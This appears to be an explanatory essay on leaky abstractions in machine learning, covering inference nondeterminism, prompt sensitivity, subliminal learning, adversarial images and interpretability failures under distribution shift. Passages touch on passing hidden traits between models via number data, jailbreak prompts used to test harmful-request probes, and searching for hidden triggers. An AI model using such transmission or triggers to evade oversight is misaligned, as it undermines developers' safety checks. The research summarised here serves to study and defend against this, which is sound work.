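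Thinking Machines Lab sent the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to the language model Qwen3-235B 1,000 times at temperature zero. It got 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. The first 102 tokens were always the same. At the next token, the answers split: 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 gave it as "New York City". The leak is about 0.07 bits at that token and between 3.7 and 6.3 bits for the whole answer.

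*MarginGate* (Chu, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) compared batched runs of five models with a fixed reference. At steps where the two texts were still identical, the runs chose different next tokens 0.3% to 1.3% of the time. At a constant rate of 0.5%, half of all answers would diverge within about 140 tokens, and more than 99% within 1,000.

Chu and colleagues also compared the internal values the model stores for each token. The difference between the runs stayed roughly flat until the first different token, then jumped. Choosing a token discards most of the rounding error, much as rounding hid the second path in the network that adds three numbers.

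The error usually changes the model's choice of token only when two tokens are nearly tied. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty, 2026) found 62 changed tokens in 32,640 steps of a small Qwen model, all among the 4.3% of steps where the top two scores differed by less than 0.05. But in one reasoning model that Chu and colleagues tested, about 10% of the changes involved a token outside the 50 most likely.

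### How much accuracy and length vary

Yuan and colleagues ran four models on 12 setups that varied in GPU type (two types), number of GPUs (two or four), and batch size (three sizes). They compared BF16, a common number format that keeps two to three decimal digits, with FP32, which keeps about seven. The table gives standard deviations across the 12 setups for a reasoning model and an ordinary one. AIME and MATH500 are sets of math problems.

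| Model and number format | AIME accuracy (points) | AIME answer length (tokens) | MATH500 accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, BF16 | 9.15 | 9,190 | 1.04 |
| Same, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, BF16 | 1.71 | 211 | 0.83 |
| Same, FP32 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The 9.15 points on AIME amount to fewer than three problems, because the test has only 30. On the 500 problems of MATH500, gains and losses mostly cancel out. More than 90% of the reasoning model's answers there diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32, yet its accuracy varied by only about one point. Even with the questions fixed, the arithmetic therefore almost always affects the exact wording of a long answer, though it has little effect on the average score.

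The correctness of individual answers can vary more between runs than overall accuracy does. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) reports that up to 9.8% of answers to school mathematics problems switched between right and wrong from one run to another, while accuracy stayed between 61.0% and 64.3%. On short classification tasks, at most 1.5% of answers switched.

### Removing the effect

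Software can add numbers in the same order whatever the batch. When Thinking Machines Lab did this, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical. But the software ran slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a test of 1,000 short requests. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of about 34% after building the method into SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. *LLM-42* (2026) measured a 63% loss of speed for matrix multiplication alone, and suggests that such slowdowns may be why people mostly reserve this mode for debugging and verification.

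Newer methods have less overhead. Chu and colleagues recompute only the steps where the top two tokens have close scores. In Llama-3.1-8B, this meant recomputing 18.56% of steps and made the answers fully repeatable. *CoRun* (2026) instead controls the shape of the batches, and handles 15% to 324% more work than the fixed-order method in the same time.

Another approach is to keep more digits. Full FP32 doubles memory use and running time, so Yuan and colleagues store the weights in 16 bits and convert them to 32 bits for each calculation. This uses 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverge.

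Nagisettygari and Sindiramutty trained the model itself to avoid near-ties. The share of answers that depended on the batch fell from 53.8% to 38.1%, but accuracy also fell by 1.3 to 2.9 points. They also found that a test can miss the problem because of the text length it happens to use. One model's scores didn't depend on the batch size for texts of 512 tokens, but for texts of 384 tokens, two of the three batch sizes they tried slightly changed the scores at more than half of the steps.

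### Prompt formatting

Test prompts often include a few worked examples before the question, whose answers can be labeled "Answer:" or "ANSWER -". Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) found in *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* that such formatting choices changed the accuracy of LLaMA-2-13B by up to 76 percentage points. The problem remained in larger models and in models trained to follow instructions. A format that worked well for one model was only slightly more likely to work well for another.

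The 76-point figure is a maximum, and most changes have much smaller effects. *A Single Character can Make or Break Your LLM Evals* (2025) varied only the character that separates the worked examples. In one set of results, accuracy was between 79.0% and 81.4% for 29 of the 30 characters and 65.0% for the question mark. In another set, accuracy ranged from 35% to 75%.

Some of the reported sensitivity to prompt wording comes from how the answers are scored. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models with 12 prompt templates. When they scored the answers by fixed rules, Gemma-2's accuracy on a set of science questions ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When another language model judged whether each answer was right, the standard deviation fell to half a point. They conclude that prompt sensitivity may be more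 an artefact of evaluation than a flaw in the models.

I think this is right about average scores but understates how much individual answers vary. Two templates can have the same accuracy while getting different questions right. Hua and colleagues also had people check answers to 300 questions, and only 73% of the questions got the same verdict under all 12 templates.

*Brittlebench* (2026), which covers leading open and commercial models, reports that changes to the input that preserve its meaning can lower scores by up to about 21% and account for up to half of the variation in performance. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models of up to 8 billion parameters with methods meant to make them less sensitive to prompts, but the gap between the best and worst prompt was still 40% to 57% of performance. Their prompts differed in wording and structure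 as well as punctuation. Their main score measures overlap with the expected words, so rigid scoring may explain part of the gap.

The thesis *Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) attributes 54% of the variability on individual examples to how a template interacts with the example. A template that helps with one question may hurt on the next, so users can't eliminate this variability by finding a single best template.

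The answer format a user requests can also affect accuracy, even in a recent commercial model. *Capacity, Not Format* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 scored 5.3 points lower on AIME when it had to answer in a structured format. Requiring that format changes more than presentation, though, because it gives the model an extra task.

### Subliminal learning

Cloud and colleagues (2025) found that a language model can pick up a preference from training data that doesn't mention it, and called this subliminal learning. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the experiment with open models:

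1. Tell a model, the *teacher*, that it loves cats, and ask it to continue lists of three-digit numbers.
2. Discard any reply that contains anything except numbers and separators.
3. Train another copy of the model, the *student*, on 10,000 of the remaining replies, without the instruction about cats.
4. Ask the student about its favourite animal, using 50 different prompts 100 times each.

The student often names cats more than it did before. When Cloud and colleagues trained students on numbers from a teacher without that instruction, the preference didn't appear. It also generally didn't appear when the teacher and student started from different models. This suggests the numbers don't contain a message about cats that any reader could decode.

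A short calculation shows why a shared starting model matters. Suppose the teacher and student begin with the same weights, and the teacher's weights then change by a small amount Δ. Let J be a table of how much each output on the number task changes when each weight changes. The teacher's outputs change by JΔ. If the student takes a small training step to bring its outputs closer to the teacher's, its weights move in the direction JᵀJΔ. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

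Δ · JᵀJΔ = ‖JΔ‖²,

which can't be negative. Copying the teacher's numbers therefore pulls the student's weights towards the teacher's, and those weights also affect what it writes about animals. A student with different starting weights has a different J, so the argument no longer works.

Cloud and colleagues proved a more general result, which gives the direction of a small step but not the size of its effect on any particular trait. It also applies only loosely to a teacher model that gets its preference from an instruction, because an instruction doesn't change the weights.

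Later researchers looked for the digits that pass on the preference. Zur and colleagues (2025) suggested that some tokens are entangled, so that making "cat" more likely also makes certain numbers more likely, and training on those numbers could then make "cat" more likely. Schrodi and colleagues (2025) traced the effect to the places where the teacher and student would predict different tokens. When they left these tokens out of training, the effect disappeared.

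Nief and colleagues found that the effect is fragile. They used LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains a small addition to them. The size of this addition depends on a number called the rank. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers. After training on numbers from a teacher model with a preference for wolves, it did so in 1.0% of answers at rank 2, 50.4% at rank 32, and 22.0% at rank 256. A preference for dolphins didn't transfer at any rank, and no preference transferred when they trained all the weights instead.

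The effect also depended on Qwen's default system prompt, a short text before the conversation that tells the model its name. At rank 32, leaving this prompt out of the final test reduced mentions of wolves from 50.4% to 12.9%. In tests with cats and eagles, switching on the LoRA addition only at the word "Qwen" recovered most of the effect.

Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is an artefact of LoRA, and their evidence supports this for the open models they tested. But Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models that they trained through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't disclose the details of how that service trains models. Even if the effect is limited to LoRA, it could still matter in practice, because LoRA is a common way to adapt models.

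### Adversarial images and non-robust features

An adversarial image is one that someone has altered, often too slightly for people to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. For example, an altered photo of a dog still looks like a dog, but the classifier labels it a cat. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) attributes this to *non-robust features*, patterns that do predict the label but that a small change to the image can reverse.

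Suppose an image consists of 3,072 numbers. Each number averages +0.05 in pictures of cats and −0.05 in pictures of dogs, with independent random variation of about 1. One number alone is almost useless for telling them apart, but the sum of all the numbers averages +154 for cats and −154 for dogs, with a variation of about 55. A classifier that uses the sign of the sum is therefore right 99.7% of the time. An attacker who lowers every number in a cat picture by 0.1 lowers the sum by 307, which nearly always changes the classification to dog. Raising or lowering each number by 0.1 at random typically moves the sum by only about 6, because the changes mostly cancel out.

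The same contrast applies to real classifiers, though they are more complicated. Someone who knows the weights of an ordinary image classifier can usually find a tiny change to an image that fools it, while random noise of the same size rarely does. Screening therefore fails more often when someone is looking for a failure.

To test whether these patterns carry real information, Ilyas and colleagues altered images until a classifier assigned them to a different class, then relabelled them with that class. To a person, the resulting training set looks mislabelled, with pictures of dogs labelled "cat". Yet new networks trained on these images learned to classify ordinary photographs, so the faint patterns must have been real evidence of an image's class.

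Whether such a pattern counts as a leak depends on which outcome is being predicted. Once someone knows the animal's shape, the pattern adds almost nothing about which animal is in the photograph, but it can still change the network's output. A description of the network that includes only shapes therefore leaks, while one that also includes the pattern might not.

The line between robust and non-robust features may not be sharp. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features respond to small parts of things people also use, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) questions whether non-robust features are as useful as ordinary ones, arguing that networks can't learn good general-purpose representations from them alone.

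Other adversarial images may not use any pattern in the data. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) calls these "adversarial bugs" and describes them as blind spots in one set of weights. We can tell the difference by checking whether the detail helps a newly trained network, since a blind spot in one network wouldn't help another learn to recognise cats. By this test, the patterns that Ilyas and colleagues found are features that people don't use. The digits in subliminal learning are closer to a bug, because they generally affect only students that started from the same model as the teacher.

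## How coarse descriptions fail when inputs change

A coarse description of a network can fail because of ordinary changes in the network's inputs, as well as deliberately made adversarial images. A change in the kind of inputs a network receives is called a distribution shift. Researchers fit and check a description on a particular set of inputs. Some of the details they leave out are constant across that set, or vary so rarely that their effects average out, but these details may behave differently on other inputs. In the network that adds three numbers, the omitted path never changed the answer as long as the inputs stayed between 0 and 4.

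Methods that keep only the directions along which activations vary most are especially prone to failure when inputs change. Suppose feature A is active on half of the inputs with strength 1, and feature B, which is orthogonal to A, is active on 1% of inputs with strength 3. A feature that is active with probability p and strength s has variance p(1 − p)s², which is 0.25 for A and about 0.09 for B, so a researcher who keeps one direction will keep A's. If B is active on half of the inputs in a new setting, its variance rises to 2.25, nine times A's, but the description still omits it.

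### Matching brackets with four dimensions

In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024) looked for this kind of failure in small two-layer transformers. They trained the networks on strings of brackets of 20 types, nested up to 10 levels deep. A closing bracket has to match the most recent opening bracket that is still open, so after "( [ ] {" the only closing bracket that can come next is "}". The test counted only closing brackets at least 10 positions after their partners.

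The trained networks seemed to solve this in two steps. The first layer worked out how deeply nested each bracket was, and the second used the depth to find the right opening bracket. An attention head does such a search by comparing a vector for the current position, the *query*, with a vector for each earlier position, a *key*. Friedman and colleagues simplified the second layer's search in three ways:

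- **Projection** keeps only the few directions along which queries and keys vary most, measured on 1,000 training strings.
- **Clustering** replaces each query and key with the nearest of a small set of typical vectors from the same strings.
- **One-hot attention** puts all the attention on the best match, where the original network spreads some of it over other positions.

They then compared the simplified networks with the originals on three kinds of string: those whose pattern of opening and closing brackets also occurred in training, those with a new pattern, and those with deeper nesting. The original networks were perfect on familiar patterns, nearly perfect on new ones, and about 75% accurate on deeper nesting.

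The four-dimensional simplified network matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of the familiar structures. On new structures the two often disagreed, although the original still got almost everything right. Someone who studied only the simplified version would have expected the original to generalise much worse than it did. Clustering led to the same kind of error.

The networks' mistakes suggest that the simplification lost some of the finer distinctions between depths. One of the strongest directions separates odd depths from even ones. When an original network or its eight-dimensional version attended to the wrong bracket at a shallow depth, that bracket was usually off by two levels, so its depth had the right parity. The finer distinctions must lie in weaker directions. The eight-dimensional version failed on some strings at depths 11 and 12 that the original handled correctly.

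One-hot attention led to the opposite error. It matched the original closely on familiar and new structures but was slightly more accurate on deeper nesting. On those strings, the original often gave the right bracket the most attention but still answered wrongly, because too much attention went to other brackets. Suppose the right bracket competes with 20 others. If its score is 5 higher than each of theirs, it gets 88% of the attention, but if its score is only 2 higher, it gets 27%. One-hot attention raises both to 100%, which changes little in the first case but hides a likely mistake in the second.

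Fitting the simplification to a wider range of inputs might close some of these gaps, but a feature can be weak on all of them and still matter. More data wouldn't correct one-hot attention, because it isn't fitted to any data.

### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues also trained somewhat larger networks to predict the next character in Java functions with up to three levels of nesting. They simplified these networks by projecting each attention head's queries and keys separately, then compared them with the originals on characters that the originals predicted correctly. The simplified networks agreed with the originals less often on JavaScript, PHP and Go than on Java. There was no visible gap on Java with deeper nesting, perhaps because nearby text in real code gives other clues about which bracket comes next.

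The gap was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function. It was smaller for spaces and Java's reserved words, which depend more on the characters just before them. Reducing one head from 64 dimensions to 16 lowered agreement on repeated names to 75% in Java and to as little as 61% in an unfamiliar language. That head seems to be an *induction head*, which finds an earlier occurrence of the current text and copies what followed it.

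The networks were small, and the researchers simplified only one head at a time. The results show that close agreement on familiar inputs can coexist with large errors on other inputs, but we can't infer from them how large the errors would be in a modern language model.

### Networks that read colour instead of shape

A coarse description can also identify the wrong variable. *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models* (Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues, 2026) introduces an image task in which this error is easy to miss. Each image shows three handwritten digits, and a digit is "large" if it is at least 5. The first digit is a pointer that selects the left one of the other two digits if it is small and the right one if it is large. The correct label is whether the selected digit is large.

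In the training images, large digits were coloured close to red and small digits close to green. A network could therefore use each digit's shape or only its colour, and both rules gave the same label on every image. But if someone recolours a pointer from a red 7 to a green 7, a network that uses shape still selects the right-hand digit, while one that uses colour selects the left-hand digit.

Khanzadeh and colleagues trained ordinary convolutional networks on up to 60,000 such images. The networks made no errors on new images of the same kind, but had learned to read colour. Separately, the researchers audited networks with one internal unit for each digit's apparent size, so that they could check an explanation against every allowed edit. The disagreement rates from the two experiments measure different things:

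| Networks | Edits | Failures of the shape rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, colour always follows size | One digit | 26% wrong label |
| Ordinary, one digit in ten has a random colour | One digit | 3% wrong label |
| Audited colour readers | Cost up to 1 | 32% off by more than 0.05 |
| Same | Cost up to 0.5 | 6% off by more than 0.05 |

The size of a recolouring edit is the change in the digit's colour on a scale where green is 0 and red is 1. Swapping a digit for one of the other size counts as an edit of size 1. In the audited networks, the error is the difference between the predicted and actual output probability. The ordinary networks' rate of 26% matches that of a rule that uses only colour, so it doesn't show that they mostly use shape. Many edits, such as recolouring the digit that the pointer doesn't select, don't affect the label under either rule.

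More images of the original kind would not have helped, because colour and size always went together in them, as D and C do in the version of the two-bit example where we can't tell from the data which one matters. Khanzadeh and colleagues proved that, in such cases, no amount of further observation removes the risk of choosing the wrong rule. Exceptions to the pattern did help. Giving one digit in ten a random colour reduced the ordinary networks' errors to 3%.

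The researchers also developed a way to choose informative edits. It starts with every explanation that fits the observed images, including mixtures of shape and colour. It then repeatedly makes the smallest edit for which the remaining explanations give different predictions, and discards those that were wrong. It stops when no edit within the size limit can separate the remaining explanations. If the true explanation was on the original list, all those left correctly predict the network's response to every edit within the limit. With a limit of 0.5, this took an average of 13.6 edits per image. The guarantee was correct in all 1,728 runs where the list included the true explanation.

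But the method can't detect an error that every explanation shares. In three of the audited networks, the information about the pointer travelled by a separate route, so overwriting the pointer's unit did not affect the output. Every explanation on the list predicted that it would. Because the explanations agreed, testing this prediction could not help choose between them. When the researchers allowed internal interventions and a cost of up to 1, 97% of the runs on these networks ended in a false guarantee. Twenty more interventions, chosen at random, exposed 69% of the false guarantees. Some random testing is therefore worthwhile even after all the explanations researchers have thought of agree.

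### Feature probes on unfamiliar inputs

A *probe* is a simple classifier that predicts a property of the input from a network's activations. A plain probe uses the whole activation vector, while a feature probe uses a few entries from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary. Researchers had hoped feature probes would stay more accurate when the input distribution shifted. If the dictionary has an entry for the concept itself, a probe that uses only this entry has fewer chances to rely on coincidences in the training data.

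In most tests, however, feature probes generalised worse. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared the two kinds of probe on eight datasets whose test examples differed from the training examples, for instance in language. In one task, the probe had to tell whether a text contained the phrase "living room". A single feature scored 0.99 on English text, but only 0.64 when the researchers translated the test examples into French. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one, so guessing would score 0.5.

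The feature responded much more strongly to the English phrase than to its translation into any of 15 languages, and it didn't respond to the French at all. "Mentions of living rooms" therefore described the feature well on English text but not in general. Kantamneni and colleagues also checked whether irrelevant features were lowering the probes' scores. Removing the features that seemed least relevant raised the scores on two tasks by 0.024 and 0.052, much less than the shift had lowered them, so most of the drop came from relevant features that didn't generalize to the new inputs.

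Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind chose a task closer to practical use, detecting harmful requests to a chat model. They trained probes for this task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks and Deprioritising SAE Research* (2025; SAE stands for sparse autoencoder). The shifted test used requests from other datasets, new jailbreaks (prompts meant to get around a model's safety training), and harmless requests that looked harmful, such as a request to list synonyms for the words in a dangerous question.

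The plain probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on the shifted ones. No single feature could fit the training examples well. A probe with about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on the shifted ones. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Smith and colleagues also trained plain probes on the autoencoder's reconstructions, which lack the remainder. This lowered the score by 0.0018 on familiar test requests and by 0.048 on shifted ones, about 27 times as much. The remainder evidently contains information about harmful intent that matters mostly on unfamiliar requests. The ratio may exaggerate the difference, though, because a probe that scores close to 1.0 on familiar requests can lose some information without making more mistakes.

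In a comment on the post, the researcher Sam Marks objected that the experiment doesn't test how well a dictionary describes a model. Even a perfect dictionary might not produce better probes, because it isn't obvious that classifiers built from a few sensible concepts generalise better. Smith and colleagues had themselves become unsure that an ideal autoencoder should perform better. Another commenter suggested that a model's concept of harm might differ slightly from the benchmark's, so a feature could describe the model correctly and still misclassify some requests.

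These objections limit the conclusion about dictionaries in general, but they explain the drop from 0.99 to 0.64 less easily, because "living room" has a clear meaning in both languages. A probe also measures only what information the activations contain. The model might still recognise a French living room through other features, in which case the error would be in the researcher's description rather than in the model.

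The results for features are mixed. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Generalize?* (2025) tested whether probes could detect whether a model had enough information to answer a question. The best features were about 80% accurate on familiar data, compared with 90% for plain probes. A few features matched the plain probe on one of the unfamiliar datasets, but it is hard to know in advance which features will do so.

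### New combinations of familiar features

When a network stores more features than it has dimensions, plain probes can fail on new combinations of features. *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) trained probes on data in which features 1 and 2 occurred together, as did features 2 and 3. The probes then failed on data in which features 1 and 3 occurred together.

Suppose three features share two dimensions, with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−1, −1). In the training data, features 1 and 3 are never active together, so the first coordinate is positive exactly when feature 1 is active, and a probe that checks that coordinate's sign detects feature 1 perfectly. On a new input where feature 1 has strength 1 and feature 3 has strength 2, the activation vector is (−1, −2), and the probe wrongly classifies feature 1 as absent.

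The features can still be recovered from this vector. If at most two features are active and no strength can be negative, only strengths of 1 and 2 for features 1 and 3 produce it. *Sparse coding*, which searches for the smallest set of features that explains a vector, would find them. The sparse autoencoders in this study don't do this search, and they also failed on new combinations. However, sparse coding still needs the right directions, and nobody has a list of the true directions in a real language model to check against.

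### Causal variables that predict mistakes

Researchers have had more success with variables that they first tested by intervention. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, used such variables to predict whether Llama-3-8B-Instruct would answer unfamiliar questions correctly. Their best method, *counterfactual simulation*, starts with a coarse model of how the network solves a task and a direction or set of directions, V, that stores its main variable. It then has three steps:

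1. Run the network on the new question and record its answer and the value of V.
2. Copy this value into runs on several familiar questions that the network answers correctly.
3. Check how often those runs now give the answer that the coarse model predicts from V.

In the simplest case, the predicted answer is the one the network gave to the new question. Everything in the activations outside V comes from the familiar questions, and Huang and colleagues call this the *background*, B. Averaging over many backgrounds estimates

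P(Y | V) = average over B of P(Y | V, B).

The new answer should stay the same after the move if V screens off the background, but probably won't if something else about the new question produced it. The method therefore tests each question for leaks and uses a leak as a warning that the answer is wrong.

The table compares the method with two others on some of the shifted tasks. The scores mean the same as they did for the probes above, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

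| Task and change | Model's own confidence | Probe on the background | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is a price within a range? New currency format | 0.63 | 0.56 | 0.86 |
| Who received the object? Names from another language | 0.77 | 0.54 | 0.997 |
| Facts about people and places, new worked examples | 0.74 | 0.84 | 0.93 |
| Multiple-choice exam questions, added distraction | 0.77 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

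Counterfactual simulation did best in 8 of the 10 shifted settings, which is good evidence that a coarse variable can remain informative outside the data on which researchers found it. For names, the network's accuracy fell from 98% to 83%, and the method identified the mistakes almost perfectly.

Counterfactual simulation worked less well where the coarse model was vaguer, as with the exam questions, which range from law to algebra and share little except their multiple-choice format. On the original versions of these questions, the network's confidence predicted mistakes slightly better than counterfactual simulation did (0.81 versus 0.79).

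A variable can also pass causal tests but be a poor warning sign. Huang and colleagues found some early-layer variables with high interchange intervention accuracy that hardly predicted mistakes, probably because the network computes them correctly even when its final answer is wrong. The method can suggest that the usual mechanism has failed, but it doesn't predict what the network will do instead.

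### Predicting a rule without finding its mechanism

Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, asked whether internal signs could predict a network's behaviour even if they didn't cause it. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings made of one type of bracket as valid or invalid. In the training data, every valid string was properly nested, and every invalid one had unequal numbers of opening and closing brackets. A network could therefore learn either to check the nesting or to compare the numbers of opening and closing brackets. The two rules give different answers for the string ")(", which has equal numbers but isn't properly nested.

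All the networks were at least 99% accurate on familiar strings, but on strings like ")(", most of them fell into clusters that followed one rule or the other. Among networks with two or three layers, the random starting weights could affect which rule a network learned. That difference determines how the network handles an entire class of inputs. Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026), in the position paper *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, note that researchers who study a result across many random starts implicitly treat such differences as noise.

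A few one-layer networks accepted any unfamiliar string that began with an opening bracket. They can't have relied on this rule for familiar strings, because it gets half of the invalid ones wrong. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early in training, and that the rest of the network learned to suppress it only on familiar inputs. If so, a complete and accurate account of how these networks handle familiar strings could leave out the part that controls their behaviour on unfamiliar ones.

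To predict which rule a network would apply to unfamiliar strings, the researchers looked for attention heads that separate a string's violations from its other positions. A violation is a position where the closing brackets so far outnumber the opening ones. Networks with heads that did this on familiar strings were more likely to check the nesting on unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues then ablated the attention patterns by making every head attend equally to all earlier positions. In networks whose heads attended to violations, accuracy on unfamiliar strings fell, as one would expect if those heads helped to check the nesting. But accuracy rose in networks with another common type of head, which attends to violations only if the string's last position is itself a violation. These heads were a sign that the network had learned the nesting rule, yet they interfered with applying it.

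The researchers found a similar sign in 79 networks that turned statements into questions. Given "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait", a network should move "does" to the front. Some networks used the sentence's structure to choose which auxiliary verb to move, while others moved the first one, which gives the same answer here but not in every sentence. Attention heads that attended to the main verb's "does" predicted which rule a network had learned, but ablating them changed almost nothing.

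A description can therefore predict behaviour on new inputs without being faithful to the mechanism. But this kind of prediction requires a large group of similar networks and knowledge of how at least some of them behave on the new inputs. Developers of a large language model usually have only a few comparable models.

The bracket experiment also casts doubt on ablations done only on familiar inputs. Removing the attention patterns lowered accuracy on familiar strings by just 0.6% on average but had large effects on unfamiliar ones, and the two effects were only weakly correlated (0.24). Self-repair may hide the damage on familiar strings but fail on unfamiliar ones.

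### How large a shift can an abstraction tolerate?

Researchers can look for a description that remains accurate across a range of shifts, instead of testing one after a shift. An ordinary causal abstraction has to match the detailed system for one distribution of its random inputs. A stricter version, called *uniform*, has to match for every distribution, which is usually too strict a requirement. *Distributionally Robust Causal Abstractions* (Felekis, Damoulas and Giampouras, 2026) proposes a compromise that covers all distributions within a chosen distance of the observed one.

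The method measures the distance between two distributions as the root-mean-square distance the data points would have to move to turn one into the other. A matrix, T, maps the detailed variables to the coarse ones. The method alternates between finding the most damaging shift within the allowed distance and adjusting T to reduce that damage.

They also prove a limit on the error. For a single intervention, let e be the root-mean-square mismatch between the two models on the original data. If the random inputs shift by at most ε_low in the detailed model and ε_high in the coarse one, the mismatch is at most

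e + ε_high + ‖T‖ · ε_low,

where ‖T‖ is the most that T can stretch a vector. For example, if e is 0.2, both shifts are at most 0.11 and ‖T‖ is 2, the mismatch can't exceed 0.53. The guarantee covers any shift of this size, including one that an opponent chooses, and promises nothing about larger shifts. The calculation also adds the shift directly to the variables. It therefore suits small disturbances better than a new kind of input that activates a dormant mechanism.

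Somebody has to choose the allowed distance, and Felekis and colleagues provide a formula based on sample size that makes the range likely to include the distribution that produced the data. This protects against having too few samples, but it doesn't predict how far future inputs will move. The recommended distance also shrinks very slowly as the sample grows if there are many variables. With d > 2 variables in the larger model, it falls in proportion to N^(−1/d) for N samples, so halving it takes 64 times as much data for six variables and an unrealistic amount for a layer with 4,000 activations.

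In tests on simple linear systems, allowing for shifts made the abstraction slightly less accurate when no shift occurred and more accurate when the shift was large. On battery manufacturing data with heavy added noise, the average error was 297 with the recommended distance and 320 with no allowance for shifts. This difference is small given standard deviations of about 150.

The improvement was much larger on images of coloured digits, where the error fell from 22,201 to 215. The best competing method had an error of 471. A smaller allowed distance reduced the error further, to 48, but the researchers found that distance by comparing results on the shifted data, which a user wouldn't have beforehand.

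None of these experiments simplifies the internal activations of a language model. To use the method, researchers must also already know which variables influence which, and which coarse intervention corresponds to each detailed one. To apply the guarantee to the "living room" feature, they would have to know how far French prompts lie from English ones in the network's activations, and check that a single matrix describes the feature well for both languages.

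## What leaks mean for interpretability claims

A leak that ruins one claim about a network may hardly matter to another. Suppose researchers find a direction in a chat model's activations that seems to mark harmful requests. They could go on to claim any of the following:

| Claim | Test it needs | Effect of a leak |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a feature for harmful requests | Predict harmfulness from the activations on new inputs, and compare with an untrained network | Small, since other details can matter too |
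| The feature influences refusals | Change its value and see whether refusals change | Makes the effect vary between inputs |
| The feature is enough to cause a refusal | Hold it fixed and vary everything else | Contradicts the claim on the inputs where it occurs |
| An account of refusals is complete | Also disturb everything the account omits | Contradicts the claim, even if ordinary inputs never reveal it |
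| No hidden trigger makes the model comply | Search for a trigger, or prove that none exists | A single leak on a single input could be the trigger |

Evidence that a feature exists mostly shows that activations carry information about a property. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adopts Harding's 2023 criteria for when a pattern of activations represents a property. One criterion is that the activations carry enough information about the property for someone to train a classifier on them. Activations can meet it even if a hundred other details also affect refusals. The bigger risk is a wrong label, as with the "living room" feature that didn't respond to French.

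The researchers can show that the feature influences refusals by changing its value on a few requests, as long as the change acts through a path that the network normally uses. Showing that the feature is sufficient for refusal takes more work, because they have to keep it at "harmful", copy the rest of the activations from many other requests, and count the refusals. If the model refuses in 97% of these runs, the feature isn't quite sufficient, though an engineer might still find it useful.

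An account can predict every output and still describe the wrong steps, as the wrong formulas did in Méloux and colleagues' small experiments. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call agreement on outputs *behavioural* faithfulness. They call an account *explanatorily* faithful only if its intermediate steps match the network's activations at each layer. They define explanatory faithfulness for a particular set of inputs, so even a perfect match doesn't show that the account holds for other inputs.

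A claim that a network has no hidden trigger covers inputs that nobody has tried. If a researcher tests 3,000 random requests and finds no trigger, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about one request in 1,000 sets one off. A service that handles a billion requests a day could still fail almost a million times a day, and an attacker wouldn't choose requests at random.

Researchers can sometimes rule out a behavior without explaining the whole network, though. In the network that adds three numbers, rounding always removes the omitted path's effect as long as *a* stays between 0 and 4, so researchers can rule out a wrong answer in that range without knowing what the path is for. It is sometimes easier to limit what the unexplained parts could do than to explain what they do.

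### The sceptical argument

Leaks give sceptics an argument against relying on interpretability to show that a model is safe:

1. An explanation of a network leaves out detail.
2. This is safe only where the explanation screens off the detail.
3. The leaks that researchers have measured are not zero, and they depend on the inputs.
4. Claims about safety concern rare and unfamiliar inputs.
5. So present explanations can't support those claims alone.

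A defender can object that explanations don't have to lose anything, contrary to the opening premise. Ayonrinde and Jaburi treat explanation as a kind of compression, and compression can be exact. For example, one equation and the starting conditions give an ideal pendulum's position at every moment, so they can replace a table of a million measurements. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's *Principle of Explanatory Optimism* is the conjecture that people can understand the algorithms that networks use to generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability is intractable if this is false. But the conjecture doesn't cover everything a network does. They accept that networks also memorise some answers and use collections of faulty rules of thumb, and no short equation can reproduce a memorised list of phone numbers.

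The demand for screening off looks too strict, because useful sciences rest on leaky abstractions. Doctors prescribe drugs without tracking every molecule, and programmers write SQL without reading query plans. In a passage quoted on Simon Willison's weblog in 2024, the programmer Ned Batchelder advised people to find a level of abstraction that works for their task and look beneath it when they have trouble. They will find another abstraction there, not the way things really work, but it may be enough to solve the problem.

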